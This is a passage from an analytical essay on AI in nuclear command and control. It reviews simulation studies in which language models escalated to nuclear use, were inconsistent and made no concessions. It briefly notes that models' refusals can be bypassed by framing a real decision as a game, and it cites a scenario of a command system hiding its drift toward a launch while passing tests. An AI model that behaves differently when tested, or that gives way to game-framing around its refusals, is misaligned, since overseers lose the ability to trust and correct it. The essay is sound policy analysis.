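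Existing estimates are far less precise than that. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a model of false alarms to estimate the risk of war. Its median estimate is about 0.9% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. Even the bottom of that range is 2,000 times the proposed target. RAND found that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

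Saltini and Pan accept that governments may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence, or may decide that even 1 in 10 million is too high. If a nuclear war would kill a billion people, that risk equals an average of 100 deaths a year. They think trying to quantify the risk would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. That is a good reason to draw the event trees but a weaker reason to adopt the number, because a government could claim to have met the target and nobody could disprove it, which would create another false sense of security.

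The target also leaves out wars that start because deterrence fails. A system that could never launch would meet the target but might make an attack more likely. A full comparison would have to include these wars, which are even harder to estimate.

The argument from total probability is much more useful in conventional war, because a force can test operators and software on the same planted errors. If the tests show that a human approval step catches no errors, the force could reasonably remove it.

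### The argument from human prudence

1. In several crises, people held back when doctrine or procedure pointed towards escalation.
2. A machine in their place would have followed doctrine.
3. Therefore, people should keep the decision.

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* bases this argument on three cases. In 1962 almost all of Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on Cuba, but Kennedy chose a blockade and quiet diplomacy. In September 1983 Petrov judged a satellite warning false. That November, Soviet forces reacted to the NATO exercise Able Archer by loading real warheads, and the American general Leonard Perroots advised against responding in kind.

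These cases show that some people were prudent. But human judgement also produced the doctrine that Kennedy, Petrov and Perroots departed from, and it would have produced air strikes if Kennedy's advisers had voted.

Cold War wargames also produced mixed results. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) uses declassified records of games in which senior American officials faced possible nuclear war. The officials decided not to launch partly because they feared retaliation, but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. But the 1983 American wargame Proud Prophet ended in a nuclear exchange that destroyed the simulated world, as the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) recounts.

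*Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) argues that if Petrov had been a computer, he would have followed protocol. That is a fair description of a 1983 computer, but the claim is less convincing for a language model, which can produce reasons for departing from a rule, as well as bad reasons for keeping to it. Brookings concedes that very good AI might have recommended restraint in all three cases, perhaps more reliably than some people. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also accept that delegating to AI could make decisions more rational. They add that a system short of superintelligence might miss things people grasp intuitively, and that an adversary might manipulate it.

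The argument from prudence therefore depends on how AI models would actually behave, and researchers have begun to test that in simulations.

### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

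In 95% of the games, or all but one, at least one side reached the level that Payne calls tactical nuclear use.

| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) discusses the headlines that called the models "bloodthirsty". Several features of the study's design make the results less dramatic than those headlines suggest. The scale ranks threats of strategic strikes above tactical use, so the 95% may include games in which a model made such a threat without using a weapon. King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), describes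 the figure as threats.

To imitate the confusion of war, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with an action one to three steps higher. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique, emphasises that both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way. The model had chosen extreme actions, but not the most extreme one. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

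Most importantly, the rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a big enough lead won the game. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline and lost every one it played against another model. Restraint was a losing strategy under those rules, but that doesn't show it would be a mistake in a real crisis.

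Two findings are still worrying. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, so testing it only without a deadline would have made it look much safer than it was. No model made a concession in more than 600 choices, although eight of the available options were concessions. Kennedy ended the 1962 crisis with two concessions, promising not to invade Cuba and to remove American missiles from Turkey.

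A much larger study found far less willingness to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, 76 of them about escalation. Changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure turned these into 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

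Nuclear use made up no more than 2% of any model's escalation responses, and none of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of responses for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7.

Part of the reason for the difference from Payne's result is that his games involved many choices, an average of about 31 across both sides. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in 47% of games. The rest of the difference probably reflects the scoring, the deadlines and the way each move provoked the next.

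Inconsistency may matter more than aggression for anyone hoping to use a model as an adviser. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of responses when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that this difference may partly reflect the countries' real doctrines.

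Even the language a model reasons in can change its decision. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. In one version, the country was already winning and had no need to launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40% of runs in English, but in none of the 30 runs in Japanese. In a further test with English prompts, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Four of the other models launched in more than 80% of runs in every language and version.

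### What the simulations leave out

None of these studies compares the models with people on the same task, so they can't show that models judge worse than people. Five generals might also disagree about an escalation scenario, but Jensen and colleagues did not test this. They also ran the models at a setting that allows some randomness and shuffled the answers each time, which probably accounts for some of the inconsistency.

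The simulations offer a narrower range of choices than a real crisis does. In the benchmark, a model could not ask for more information, consult allies or send a private message. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, models chose it 19% of the time, and most of the alternatives they proposed resembled a listed option with conditions attached. The simulations also supply facts that a real leader would have to establish. In the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, people had to determine whether the missiles on their screens existed, and none of the simulations includes that task.

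Models may also behave differently when a decision is presented as a game. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. A model that launches in a game might refuse when the decision is real, though a planner could get past the refusal by presenting the real decision as a game.

Simulations with different designs can produce quite different results. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, describes simulations in which nuclear use was usually limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses or bargaining. The nuclear decision-support systems that armed forces may use are classified, so they could behave differently from anything in these experiments.

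The simulations are good evidence that the tested models were too inconsistent to trust with a nuclear recommendation. They don't reliably show how often a model would start a war, and developers have already replaced most of the models tested.

### What better models could and could not fix

Several objections to machine judgement concern how models perform now. A better model might give the same answer five times in a row, in any language and with or without a deadline. It might also invent fewer facts, be harder to manipulate and recommend concessions when they are worthwhile. Someone who opposes AI in nuclear decisions only on these grounds should be ready to change position as models improve.

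The objection that a system might hide its behaviour is harder to classify. Fujimoto and Benz imagine a nuclear command system that displays flawless authentication records while its internal processes move towards authorising a launch. Better training might prevent this, but a more capable model might also be better at behaving well in tests but not in use.

Two objections would remain even if a model judged better than any president. One is that a model can't be held accountable, whereas voters can remove a president and courts can try a general. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that AI would remain subordinate to "the authority and accountability vested in humans" (quoted in Peters, 2026, *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*).

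Accountability mostly works before a decision is made, so it can restrain officials even if nobody would hold elections or trials after a nuclear war. The officials in Pauly's wargames held back partly because they worried about their reputations, even though nothing real was at stake. Legitimacy also matters, since a decision that could kill millions belongs to someone whom the public has authorised to make it. This objection applies mainly to the authorising step, since a program that removes noise from a radar signal doesn't need a public mandate.

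The other lasting objection is that one model, however good, is still only one check. Strictly, this is an argument for independent evidence, which need not come from a person. An automatic check with its own sensors could meet the objection, but improving the model would not.

### Keeping the decision and using the tools

Many people who want AI in nuclear command do not want to remove anyone from it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's November 2025 study lists better confidence in warnings among the opportunities and new paths to escalation among the risks. NTI calls for innovation instead of like-for-like replacement of Cold War systems. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) expected that more autonomy, properly used, could make nuclear operations more reliable, reduce accidents and give leaders more time.

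Christopher Ford, a former US arms control official, argues in an essay for New Paradigms Forum that critics should compare AI support with what a president has now. During a missile warning, a president has a limited menu of prepared strikes and a few minutes to choose. If the president wanted to spare certain targets, software might quickly work out a new option and estimate its effects on civilians. Ford's comparison is sensible, and it suggests that the tool could strengthen the authorising step. The tool would help less if the warning were false, because the president should then not strike at all.

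Peters, of the Heritage Foundation, wants AI to predict how an adversary would respond. In his example, a model estimates that if the United States destroyed a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons, there would be a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases and a 12% chance of a nuclear response. He would treat the estimate as one input among several, and says it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it predicts better than people. That would be hard to establish, because checking a 12% forecast requires many similar crises, and there have been none. Human forecasts of nuclear responses are hard to check for the same reason, but they do not usually come with figures that look so exact.

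Ford considers full autonomy in one extreme case, after an all-out nuclear war has begun. The remaining task might then be to destroy the enemy's unused weapons as fast as possible, which he thinks could suit a machine better than managing escalation would. But someone would first have to decide that the war was all-out, and a false alarm could mislead them. If nuclear use can stay limited and lead to a pause, as in the simulations RUSI describes, a machine fighting at full speed could also remove the chance to stop the war.

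*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that the whole debate is misdirected because no leader would hand the most important decision of their life to a machine. It cites a review of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, which found none for nuclear decisions. It predicts that AI will instead raise the danger through arms races, misperception and weapons that leave people less time.

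This is probably right about most leaders, though Perimeter shows that a government can come close to automating a launch. Secret projects might also be missing from published procurement requests. Official promises also support this view of leaders. Jensen and colleagues find that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will control the use of nuclear weapons. But a leader could keep most of those promises, and give up no authority, while software took over the input and checking steps.

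The table shows how far each reading supports removing people from nuclear command. It also includes two arguments that do not depend on any one reading.

| Reading or argument | Input | Checking | Authorising | Executing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards worked | Supports automatic fault detection | Supports adding automatic checks, not removing people | No support, because locks do not decide | Some support, if locks and relays stop unauthorised orders as well as crews do |
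| Deterrence worked | Little bearing | Some support if checks take too long for forces to survive | Some support for states that fear losing their leaders or weapons | Weak support, since a few refusals would not save an attacker |
| Human judgement worked | Supports keeping people who can report doubts | Strong support for keeping people with their own evidence | Supports keeping people, but depends on who they are | Little bearing on false alarms, because crews don't know the reasons for an order |
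| The world was lucky | Fits replacing people or improving barriers | Fits replacing people or adding checks | Fits a lower alert level at least as well as replacement | Little bearing |
| People caused alarms | Supports automating routine data handling | No support, because people caught the errors here | No support | No support |
| Only total probability matters | Supports removal if tests show fewer errors | Supports removal if joint failures become rarer | Nobody can measure it | Supports removal if unauthorised launches become no more likely |
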